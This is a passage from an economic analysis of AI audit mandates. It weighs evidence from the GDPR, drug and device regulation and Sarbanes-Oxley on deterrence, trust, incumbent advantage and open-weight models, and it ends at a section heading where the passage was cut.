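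The fall was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so some investors may only have postponed their decisions until the rules were clearer. The data end less than a year after the law took effect, which is too early to show how much of the investment came back.

A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated American investors from EU ones. It found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American companies. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals alongside European partners, who presumably understood the new rules better. A revised design, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), compares industries that use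 a lot of data with industries that use less, in both Europe and America. This removes any change that affected all European companies equally, such as a general slowdown. Deals with American but no European investors still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries.

These results are stronger evidence than the app exits that the GDPR had a deterrent effect, but weaker evidence about the value of what it deterred, because investors were funding future products whose value was uncertain. Some of the companies that lost funding may have planned to use personal data in harmful ways, and such plans are probably more common at data-heavy companies.

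Consumer-facing companies lost investment after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two years before anyone had to comply. The AI Act could have the same effect. The EU adopted it in 2024, so investors can avoid start-ups with high-risk products well before the duties begin in December 2027. A study that treated the years just before that date as unregulated could miss much of the deterrence.

### Drugs and medical devices

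American drug law offers an older test of whether checks before sale keep useful products off the market. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works, not only that it is safe, before selling it. In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to predict what would have happened without the change. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman estimated that the change hurt consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their drug purchases would have.

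Peltzman also examined whether the missing drugs would have been useful. If companies had sold many useless drugs before 1962, doctors should have stopped prescribing them after some experience, and sales should have dropped. He found little sign of such a drop and concluded that regulators could have improved little on the market.

Later work weakened both parts of the argument. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it fell abroad too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. Regulation probably explains much of the American decline, but not all of it.

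The second criticism is that Peltzman trusted doctors to stop prescribing drugs that didn't work. When the government reviewed more than 3,000 products that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, it eventually judged about a third of them ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing many of these, so steady sales were poor evidence that a drug worked. An employer who buys hiring software is in a similar position, because she never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

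The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, is closer to the AI Act because it uses the same kind of conformity assessment and the same system of notified bodies. It made manufacturers get new certificates for many devices already on sale, and some said they would rather withdraw products than pay for this. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, because the notified bodies could not keep up and hospitals faced shortages.

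Announced withdrawals are a poor measure of the loss. Manufacturers may have been about to retire some old models anyway, and companies that wanted a postponement had a reason to sound alarmed. The withdrawals that worried doctors most involved devices with very few users, such as those for children born with heart defects. The manufacturer's captured share of the value is low for these devices, because it earns little from them however much they are worth to the children who need them.

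Drug approval is much stricter than most AI audits. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, which can take years of clinical trials. Illinois, by contrast, lets developers release models between audits, and most providers under the AI Act will assess themselves. Peltzman's figures are therefore a better guide to a licensing system for AI than to the mandates legislators have passed.

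AI products also change much faster than drugs. A year's delay is a small part of a drug's useful life but could be half of an AI system's. An AI system may also need another check after each major update, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. And because developers can often correct faulty software within days of discovering a problem, there is less to gain from catching every fault before release.

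### What a convincing estimate would need

A good study of AI audits would need similar systems that the mandate does not cover, to show what would have happened without it. The EU's new timetable provides a rough comparison, because stand-alone high-risk systems come under the rules eight months before those inside regulated products. Researchers could compare launches and withdrawals in the two groups during those eight months. They would also need records from before the AI Act was adopted, since developers and investors may have reacted early. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a medical device containing AI already faces checks that a hiring tool does not.

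Researchers would also need to find the deployments that never happened. Public product lists don't contain them, but a company's internal records might show that managers tested a tool and rejected it, and why. Researchers would have to separate systems that companies abandoned from those they delayed or redesigned, because a vendor that removes a risky feature to escape the high-risk category has not been deterred in the same way as one that closes down.

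An experiment could measure both the number and the value of the systems that audit fees deter. A government that could afford to pay for only half of the applicants' audits could choose the recipients by lottery. If the winners deployed more systems than the losers, the fee would otherwise have stopped those extra systems, and researchers could measure how much people used them and what harm they did.

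In the running example, each extra system would cause 20 of harm without an audit. The extra systems would be worth more than that on average, 25, at a captured share of 0.16, but only 16 at a share of 0.25. To measure the harm, researchers would need the auditors' findings from before any repairs, because repairs would hide half of it.

A lottery of this kind would measure the effect of the fee, but not the effect of the wait or of the legal worries that seem to have influenced the managers in the 2019 experiment. A second lottery, for early appointments with an auditor, could measure the effect of the wait. Neither lottery would work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them to compare and the fee is trivial for all of them. For those companies, release dates in different countries will probably remain the best evidence.

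## Can audits raise adoption by making AI more trustworthy?

Audits can also increase adoption. Some buyers don't buy AI systems because they cannot tell a good one from a bad one, while others choose the cheapest because price is the only difference they can see. If a credible audit identifies the good systems, more of them may sell. A study that counts only the products that audit fees keep off the market would miss these extra sales.

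### Why good products can fail to sell

The economist George Akerlof explained the problem in 1970 with the market for used cars. Sellers know whether a car is reliable and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep their cars. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

The same could happen with hiring software. Suppose half of the tools are accurate, and each is worth $10,000 a year to an employer and costs $7,000 a year to supply. The rest are inaccurate, and each is worth $2,000 and costs $1,000. An employer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $6,000, so the makers of accurate tools lose money and leave, even though each of their tools is worth $3,000 more than it costs. If a $2,000 audit could prove that a tool was accurate, its maker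 could charge up to $10,000 and stay in business. A $4,000 audit would not help, because the total cost would exceed what the tool is worth.

In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni described what economists now call credence goods, whose quality stays unclear even after use. A used-car buyer later finds out whether the car was any good, but a driver who pays for a repair may never know whether the car needed it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice may never learn that the answer was wrong. Reviews and reputation work poorly for such products. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) cites experiments by Biermann and colleagues in which people could still see algorithmic advice as a credence good after using it repeatedly.

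### How a market gets stuck on low quality

Zhang and colleagues model two AI companies that each choose between a basic system and a more reliable one. The reliable system is slower, costs more to run and requires an upfront investment. Its supplier can pay for a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it. The others notice the slowness and the price, but not the reliability. On average, users therefore see the reliable system's advantage as

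perceived advantage = share of users who understand × value of reliability − cost of slowness.

Everyone who uses a reliable system benefits, including people who don't understand its certificate. But the company's income depends on the advantage users perceive, so it can have too little reason to invest in reliability.

Putting illustrative numbers into the paper's equations shows how large the gap can be. Suppose reliability is worth 12 to each user, slowness reduces that value by 1, and the reliable system costs 2 more per user to run. Upgrading also requires an investment of 2 for every user in the market. A quarter of users would recognise the system's reliability without a certificate, and the most profitable level of certification raises this to 35%. If both companies sell the basic system, each earns 5. A company that upgrades wins 52% of the market and earns 5.2 after paying for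 certification, but before paying for the investment. It would spend 2 to gain 0.2, so neither company upgrades. Yet society would gain about 2.5, after all costs, if one of them did. Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap".

Three possible remedies for unreliable AI work through different people. Better certification gives informed buyers more influence, a minimum standard removes the basic system from sale, and liability makes unreliability more expensive for the supplier.

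| Policy | What it takes in this example | Result | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer, standardised certification | About 65% of users recognise reliability before any certificate, up from 25% | One company upgrades | 3.0 |
| Liability | A company expects to pay about 4.8 more per user for the basic system | One company upgrades | 3.0 |
| Minimum standard | A ban on the basic system | Both upgrade | 5.0 |

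The standard does best here because every user values reliability highly. If reliability were worth only 5, as it might be for casual brainstorming, the same standard would leave society worse off by 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour standards for particular high-stakes uses. They recommend liability where users cannot judge quality but a court could trace the harm to its source. They also suggest reducing liability for providers that pass certain audits, so that both audits and liability would reward quality.

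An audit mandate can work like certification or like a minimum standard. New York City's law requires employers to publish audit results but sets no pass mark, so it works like certification. The EU's high-risk rules work more like a minimum standard, because a provider may not sell a system that fails to meet them.

The model cannot show whether audits raise total adoption, because every user in it buys from one of two companies and certification affects only which one they choose. The model also leaves out harm to outsiders. It assumes that users who don't understand a certificate give it no weight, though real buyers may trust a logo they don't understand.

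### Do people respond to labels?

Whether audits raise adoption therefore depends heavily on what share of users understand and act on a certificate, and there is little evidence on this. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. One interviewee, a developer, said he had no problem with trust because he chose the model himself.

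*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of certificates for automated investment advisers, reviews earlier research and finds mixed results. Seals on shopping websites increased trust in one study, but another study of labels found no effect, as did 2024 research on AI certification labels. Some work suggests that a label helps only when people's trust in a product is below a certain level. If so, a certificate would help an unknown vendor more than a famous one. In survey data, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because respondents give up nothing by saying that certificates matter.

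A larger experiment tested how people respond to warnings about an AI system's flaws. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports on 2,610 people who used an AI system prone to flattery, with either no label or one of three increasingly severe labels. A label that only identified the system as AI made no detectable difference. A warning about its flattery reduced people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 standard deviations. If half of them would otherwise have returned, a shift of that size would reduce the share to roughly 44%. The warnings also slightly reduced trust but had limited effect on how much the AI's advice swayed people.

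The experiment tested warnings, not audit certificates, so a favourable audit might have a different effect. But it gives reason to doubt that a label alone will change demand much. An audit that publishes poor results may also reduce adoption, which would be a benefit if the system really is poor.

Some people never read a label because they don't know they are using AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) cites a survey of 6,000 consumers in six countries. Only 34% thought they had ever used AI, although respondents' answers showed that 84% had. Certification probably works better for businesses that buy AI, because they are more likely to know what they are buying and may have staff who can read an audit report.

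### The UK government's attempt to count trust

The UK government commissioned an early attempt to include trust in a cost-benefit calculation, Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023). The report compares two hypothetical sets of rules against no new regulation, from 2023 to 2032. In one, a central AI regulator requires outside assessments of high-risk systems before launch. In the other, existing regulators such as those for finance and medicine set the rules, and all AI companies assess themselves after launch.

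| Assumption or estimate | Central regulator | Existing regulators |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies banned | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| AI companies treated as high-risk | 8% | 4% |
| Yearly cost to a small company with two high-risk products | £67,812 | £59,519 |
| Average rise in trust, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Rise in AI purchases because of trust | 0.38% | 0.81% |

Frontier Economics assumes that companies pass half of their compliance costs on to customers, and that a company leaves the market if the rest exceeds its profit. Bans cause the largest loss of revenue, because a banned company of average size loses all its revenue, while compliance costs mostly drive out the smallest companies. The UK Government reports that the central regulator would cost the industry £3 billion more in revenue over the decade than existing regulators would. Much of that difference comes from the assumption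 that existing regulators would ban half as many companies, which is based largely on interviews with experts and AI businesses.

The trust figures are even less certain. According to the Frontier Economics annexes, these figures rest solely on conversations with experts and stakeholders. The link from trust to purchases comes from an online survey about internet shopping in Pakistan. Frontier Economics calls the results indicative and recommends further research.

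None of the trust benefit in the central-regulator scenario comes from audits either. Frontier Economics assumes that an outside assessment adds no trust, because most people would never hear of it. Bans add 0.25 points, and rules that make companies tell people about their AI add 0.5 for the users they reach. Weighted by the share of the market affected, these effects sum to about 0.49. Frontier Economics then divides by six, the number of measures, to get 0.08, so adding a measure with no effect on trust would lower the estimate. If the effects add up instead, the trust benefit would be about six times as large.

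The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology adapted the model to count lost profit instead of lost revenue, and to include costs for businesses that use AI as well as those that sell it. It estimated that, over ten years, a central regulator would cause £6.66 billion in compliance costs and £484 million in lost profit from bans, while greater trust would add £57 million to profits. Even a gain six times as large would offset only about 5% of the compliance costs.

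The department also made a rough guess that clearer rules could increase business spending on AI by £2 billion to £4 billion a year by 2025. It assumed that better regulation would close 10% to 20% of the gap between a central forecast and an optimistic one. This would boost adoption much more than consumer trust would, but the department left it out of the totals, and little evidence supports the percentages.

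Neither calculation includes a total for the harm prevented, which Frontier Economics says it could not quantify, so the assessment's headline loss of £7.5 billion is not an estimate of net welfare. Frontier Economics offers only an illustration, in which workplace discrimination costs Britain £127 billion, AI causes 1% of it, and regulation prevents a tenth of that, for a benefit of roughly £100 million. Counting only companies' profits also leaves out most of what customers gain or lose when a product improves or disappears.

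### Real improvement and mere belief

Greater trust can reflect better systems or only a better opinion of them, and the difference matters for welfare. In the running example, at a captured share of 0.16, the mandate lowers average welfare from 30 to 28.5 because firms stop deploying systems worth less than 50. Suppose the audits also make every remaining deployment worth 10% more, perhaps because the repairs improve its accuracy. Each firm's return rises by 10%, so the threshold falls to 8 ÷ (0.16 × 1.1), or about 45.5. About 54.5% of deployments now continue. They would have been worth 72.7 on average and are now worth 80. Average welfare is

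0.5455 × (80 − 18) ≈ 33.8,

which is well above the 30 without a mandate.

Now suppose that buyers pay 10% more because they believe the audits improved the systems, but they are wrong. Firms receive the same income as before, so the same 54.5% continue. But the systems are still worth only 72.7 on average, and welfare is

0.5455 × (72.73 − 18) ≈ 29.9.

If audits only make buyers believe that AI systems are better, welfare rises by about 1.4, because buyers go ahead with deployments worth between 45.5 and 50 that the audit fee had stopped. They also pay more for the other deployments, but that money is only a transfer to sellers. If audits actually improve the systems, the same deployments return and every system in use becomes 10% more valuable, which adds another 4.0.

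False confidence helps here only because the fee had stopped too many useful systems. At a captured share of 0.44 or more, false confidence would bring back systems worth less than 18, whose audit costs and remaining harm together exceed their value. An audit that reassures people without finding faults is therefore a poor way to offset the fee's effect on adoption. Adoption figures would not show the problem, because the same number of systems continue in both cases.

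In this example, audits never raise adoption above its original level, because every firm already deploys without a mandate. They could in a market like Akerlof's, where mistrust keeps good systems from selling.

### Why don't firms buy these audits anyway?

If an audit increases sales by more than its fee, a company has good reason to buy one without being required to. The hypothetical maker of accurate hiring software, for example, would choose to pay for its $2,000 audit. Some companies already buy audits voluntarily. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* describes a rapidly emerging market for evidence that AI systems are safe.

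In the running example, no firm would buy an audit voluntarily. An audit would add 10 to the value of the best deployment, which is worth 100, but its owner, with a captured share of 0.16, would receive only 1.6 of that and pay 8 for the audit. Society would gain 12 from that audit (10 in extra value plus 10 in prevented harm, minus the cost of 8). Every other audit would also be worth its cost to society. Mandating audits produces some of these gains but still deters deployments. If the government paid for the audits, average welfare would reach 55 − 18 = 37, ignoring the cost of raising the taxes.

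Competition can discourage audits too. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argues that companies racing to enter a market may put off rigorous testing, and that price competition leaves little profit in such testing when customers know little about AI. It also warns that one serious incident could turn the public against AI generally. Because reputation is shared in this way, a careful company pays for an audit that also benefits careless rivals, which is an argument for requiring all of them to be audited.

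Mandates may be unnecessary if companies would disclose their quality voluntarily. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if sellers can reveal their quality truthfully and for free, the best will do so, then the next best, until buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Zhang and colleagues cite later work by Fishman and Hagerty, who found that voluntary disclosure may fail when some customers don't understand it, and that mandatory disclosure can then improve welfare. AI audits are also far from free, so a company without one might have a good product but too few customers to justify the fee.

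A government can sometimes fix the information problem without a mandate. If buyers don't trust certificates because every auditor uses different criteria, a public standard for auditors may be enough. California's voluntary scheme is an attempt at this. Companies can then buy an audit if their customers value the result, and those whose customers don't, such as some small vendors, can skip it.

A voluntary certificate is least useful when the audit's benefits go to people who are not customers, such as the applicants hiring software rejects. Even if every employer understood the audit, demand could be too low. Protecting those applicants would take a mandate, a subsidy, or liability that they could realistically enforce.

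## Do audit mandates protect large incumbents?

Large companies can pay for audits more easily than small ones, so a mandate may give them an advantage. Suppose complying costs $200,000 a year whatever a company's size. That is 10% of revenue for a company with sales of $2 million and 0.01% for one with sales of $2 billion. If the small company had a profit margin of 8%, it now loses money. It could raise its prices, but the large company has almost no extra cost to recover and no reason to raise its own. Some small companies close and others never start. With fewer rivals, the survivors may charge more and put less effort into improving their products.

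Higher prices affect welfare because they deter deployments, just as an audit fee does, even though the money itself only moves from buyers to sellers. In the running example, the mandate raises average welfare by 2.64 when firms capture a quarter of the value. Suppose those firms buy their systems from vendors, and the mandate drives out enough vendors that the rest charge 4 more. A firm now needs a return of 12 instead of 8, so it stops deploying systems worth less than 48. Average welfare is then 0.52 × (74 − 18) = 29.1, which is 0.9 below the level without a mandate. A price rise of about 3.2 would cancel the gain.

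### When companies help write the rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want to be regulated, because a government can keep out new competitors and companies can't do that themselves. A few large companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule and can easily organise to get it, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it. One of his examples of what economists call regulatory capture was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

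An AI company could benefit in a similar way if an audit standard matched procedures that it already had and its rivals had to build from nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have supported the Illinois law, which passed the state House 110 to 0, according to *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Large AI companies also have money to spend on politics. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a fund supporting President Trump.

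But the Illinois law requires audits only from the largest developers, which is the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts. The companies may instead have supported it because one standard is cheaper to meet than several conflicting ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard. The companies may also have expected some regulation and preferred this law to a stricter one.

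### Did the GDPR help Google and Facebook?

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites while appearing to be users in France, and recorded which vendors each site's pages contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

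Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so the law almost certainly caused it. This study is more convincing than the one on app exits because Google's removal of outdated apps could also explain those exits.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration were back to their earlier levels except in advertising, the category regulators had criticised most. Advertising vendor use was still down 6%, after falling 24% in the first week, and concentration was still up 6.3%, after rising 25.3%. Johnson and colleagues put more weight on the first-week results, because websites had been adding vendors for years and this growth could hide a lasting effect of the law. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so some websites may have gone back to their old vendors once the risk of a fine seemed low.

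Websites in the study chose which vendors to drop, and those that feared fines had reason to keep the vendors with the best products or the best lawyers. The study therefore doesn't show that small vendors found the law too expensive. An employer might also switch to a famous maker of hiring software because it seems legally safer. Exempting small vendors from audits would not solve that problem, and could make it worse if employers preferred audited products. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, so they could not tell whether the extra concentration hurt anyone.

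### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost small companies

American financial law offers a closer parallel to the Illinois audit. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 makes the managers of public companies assess their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Most companies must also pay an outside auditor to check this assessment. Regulators postponed the requirement for companies with a public float (the value of the shares held by outside investors) below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the outside audit.

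In 2010 the economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the $75 million line. He estimated that the rule raised audit fees by 86%, according to *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan 2014), a review of more than 120 studies. For the average company in his sample, worth around $135 million, the increase was about $528,000, or about 0.4% of its value, in one year. Iliev found that companies also reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but that complying reduced the market value of small companies overall. Market value doesn't include benefits to anyone other than a company's own shareholders, such as greater public trust in other companies' accounts.

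The early figures probably overstate the lasting cost. Coates and Srinivasan point out that audit fees were already rising, that companies and auditors were still learning, and that some companies were belatedly complying with a 1977 law that required proper controls. In 2007 the regulator let auditors concentrate on the main risks. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the controls audit.

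In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, examined 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year the exemption ended. The sample was not representative, and the figure excludes the companies' own staff time. One biotechnology company told GAO that it expected to pay $500,000 more in fees and $400,000 more in internal costs.

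These costs fall more heavily on small companies. GAO cites two studies that found smaller companies had higher costs relative to their assets. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* notes that audits were already disproportionately expensive for small companies before the law, and that the gap widened afterward.

There is less evidence that the cost kept companies out of the market. Fewer small companies sold shares to the public after 2002, but Coates and Srinivasan cite research showing that the decline began earlier and did not reverse after Congress exempted them. A company that avoids the stock market can also stay private or sell itself to a larger company. A sale may leave the industry more concentrated even though no company has closed.

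### Staying small to avoid an audit

An exemption for small companies protects them, but it also gives them a reason not to grow. American companies must follow more disclosure and governance rules when their public float exceeds $25 million, $75 million or $700 million. *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found that unusually many companies stayed just below each threshold. An earlier version of the paper (2022) found no such cluster before a threshold existed or after it was abolished.

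Companies can reduce their public float by borrowing money and paying it out to shareholders. Borrowing more than they would like is costly, and the cost rises with the size of the reduction. A company slightly above the threshold will accept that cost to avoid the rules, but one far above it won't. For some company in between, the cost of the extra debt equals the cost of complying, so we can use the cost of its debt to measure how much it would pay to avoid regulation.

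With this method, Ewens and colleagues estimate that the rules at each threshold cost companies near it between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value, and that the rules together cost the median public company 4.3%. These figures are totals over future years, not yearly costs. In the 2022 version, they calculated that removing all the rules would raise a venture-backed company's yearly chance of going public from 0.95% to 1.4%, so the rules explain only 7.4% of the fall in that chance since before 2000. Removing Sarbanes-Oxley alone would raise it to only 0.96%, because many of these companies were small enough to be exempt already.

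Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) applied a similar method to American banks and found substantial costs, though significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. This is a reason to be cautious about the cost figures AI companies gave in interviews and surveys.

Avoiding the threshold probably did little economic damage in these cases. Companies below it carried more debt, but Ewens and colleagues found no sign that they had cut investment or changed their operations. Weber and Yang (2016), in *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*, found that small companies also made more use of leases and preferred stock, neither of which counts towards the float. Nondorf, Singer and You, in *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance*, found a less innocent tactic, in which companies temporarily held down their market value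 in the quarters when regulators measured it.

A revenue threshold could do more harm, because a company can't get below it by borrowing. Suppose a $200,000 audit applies to any company with more than $10 million in revenue, and a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. It would need $1 million in sales above the threshold to pay for the audit. If it expected to reach only $10.5 million, it would earn more by turning customers away to stay at $10 million. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the requirements as a company grows, or by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

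Exemptions also give up the benefits of the audits. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them failed to report weak controls and didn't fix the problems, which lowered operating performance by an estimated $719 million, more than the exempt companies saved. The missing reports also delayed an estimated $935 million fall in market value. Much of that was a transfer from people who bought the overpriced shares to people who sold them, so not all of it is a social cost.

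### Which developers do the frontier laws exempt?

The Illinois audit applies only to developers that both use more than 10²⁶ computing operations for a model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer that grows past the threshold has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. California and New York also use the $500 million threshold for their strictest duties.

New York originally based its threshold on spending. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The revenue threshold that replaced it better identifies which developers can afford to comply, but it is a worse measure of how dangerous their models are. A start-up that raised $2 billion and spent it on training would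 have counted as a large developer under the original law, but under the new one it doesn't count until it has enough revenue.

Computing thresholds alone will not protect small developers for long. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models today were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As training becomes cheaper, the revenue threshold will increasingly determine who must pay for an audit.

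For now, the cost of computing is a much bigger obstacle to new frontier developers than any audit. New York's original definition of a frontier model covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing and models derived from another frontier model by training on its outputs. The higher estimate for first-year compliance with that state's law, $700,000 before any auditor's fee, would add less than 1% to a $100 million computing bill. A company that can raise the money for computing can also raise it for an audit. Frontier AI was concentrated before any state required an audit, so its concentration is not evidence against mandates.

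Audits may even help new companies compete. GAO cites research on newly listed companies that could use lighter disclosure rules, including an exemption from the controls audit. Their shares sold at a larger initial discount, which suggests investors were less sure what the companies were worth. A hospital is likewise less sure about an unknown AI vendor than about Microsoft. A respected audit could help the vendor compete, though a common standard for voluntary audits might be enough.

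### Who would pay to audit an open-weight model?

Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model on their own computers. Its publisher may earn little or nothing from it, however useful it is to others, so even a modest audit fee could prevent its release. Some publishers have other income, though. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company Alibaba, which lets people download its Qwen models and charges for running them on its cloud service.

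The Illinois law is unlikely to stop many such releases. Its revenue threshold counts a whole company's sales, so a university or a small non-profit would be exempt. A company as large as Google has to pay for the yearly audit anyway, and releasing one more open model would add little to the cost.

A mandate that applied to every modified version would be far more damaging. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen alone. At $8,000 per audit, as in the running example, auditing them all would cost more than $1.2 billion. Most of these derivatives would probably disappear instead, because hobbyists and researchers share many of them for free. It makes more sense to audit the products that companies build on these models, as the EU does with its high-risk rules. A company that turns Qwen into an exam-grading tool, for example, has customers who can help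 pay for the audit.

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter arguing that open models lower costs and create competition among AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies. The letter acknowledges that developers can't control a model once they have released it and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

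The letter came a week after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that some policymakers in Washington responded to the release by raising the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The letter doesn't mention China or audit mandates. It is mainly an argument against bans and limits, and a company could sign it and still support audits. It also calls for public investment in shared tools for evaluating models, which could make audits cheaper for small developers.

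The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta as well as dozens of start-ups. OpenAI added its name later, and Anthropic is not on the list. Shepard notes that Nvidia could sell more chips if open models spread. Companies that earn their money from chips or cloud computing benefit when models are cheap, unlike companies that sell access to their own closed models. Therefore, not all large technology companies would gain from an audit rule that made open models harder to publish.

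Openness is also less certain to strengthen competition than the letter claims. In an economic model by Xu and colleagues, a developer keeps its fee low so that a business customer will use its AI model, gain experience with it and stay. If a law forces the developer to be fully open, a rival's AI model becomes so easy to adopt that the customer will leave anyway. The developer then raises its fee while it can, and society can end up worse off. This "openness trap" can disappear if the customer's experience is just as useful with the rival's AI model. The analysis is about disclosure, not audits, but it shows how a rule meant to increase competition can make a market work less well.

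### Could a few auditors dominate?

Audit mandates could also concentrate the market for audits. GAO found in 2003 that four accounting firms audited more than 78% of American public companies, and that these clients earned 99% of all public company revenue. The Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work much like these firms, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as an example of how scandal can destroy an auditor that fails. But the collapse also reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four.

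The Illinois market for auditors will be tiny. An auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, but many of the people who know most about the subject work for the developers or own shares in them. With only a handful of clients, there may be room for just two or three auditors, and losing one client could cost an auditor a third of its income.

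California's registry would cost smaller auditors more per audit. If registering and following the conduct rules costs $50,000 a year, that adds $5,000 to each audit for a firm that does ten a year and $100 for a firm that does 500. The effect may be small at first, because a 2025 version of the bill, analysed for the California Assembly, covered only audits that state law requires, and California has not yet required any from frontier developers.

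After Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors of public companies had to register with a new regulator and accept inspections. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors left the market between 2001 and 2008. These auditors tended to do worse work than the firms that took over their clients, so many of these exits probably improved audit quality. Virginia's proposed licences carry a greater risk of protecting incumbents than a registry does, because a licensing body decides who is good enough to compete. Stigler treated occupational licensing as a typical case of regulatory capture, and the first AI auditors will have the expertise and the motive to help write the entry requirements.

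### Where the argument applies

The case against mandates is strongest when small companies have to pay a fixed cost for each product and compete with companies that have already paid most of it. The EU's rules for high-risk AI come closest to this situation. A start-up with €2 million in revenue and no quality management system could spend 10% to 20% of that revenue on compliance in the first year, while an established rival might need only to update its existing procedures. Simpler paperwork for small firms reduces this difference, but they still have to do much of the compliance work.

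New York City's rule is milder because a vendor can share one audit among all its customers. This helps small employers more than small vendors. A $20,000 audit adds $20 per customer for a vendor with 1,000 customers and $2,000 per customer for a vendor with ten. The Illinois law least fits the argument that mandates protect large incumbents, since its costs fall on them.

Exempting every small vendor from audits would work poorly for hiring software, because a company with $1 million in revenue can screen more applicants than one a hundred times its size. A threshold based on the number of people a system affects would exempt a cleaning company that hires twice a year, but not a small vendor whose tool rejects thousands of applicants a month.

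## Do audit mandates push use toward unaudited systems?

A business that gives up an AI system because of an audit fee still has work to do, and often finds another way to do it. A mandate that covers only some systems can push the business toward an unaudited substitute, meaning a system or practice the mandate doesn't cover. The running example has so far left out such substitutes by assuming that a deterred deployment leads to neither value nor harm.

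An audit mandate could shift hiring toward unaudited methods in four ways. A recruiter whose employer has dropped its screening software might paste applications into a chatbot on her personal account. An employer might turn to a foreign tool, or build its own on a downloaded model. It might keep its current software but describe it as one factor among many, so that the law no longer applies. Or it might go back to having managers read every application.

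### Switching in the running example

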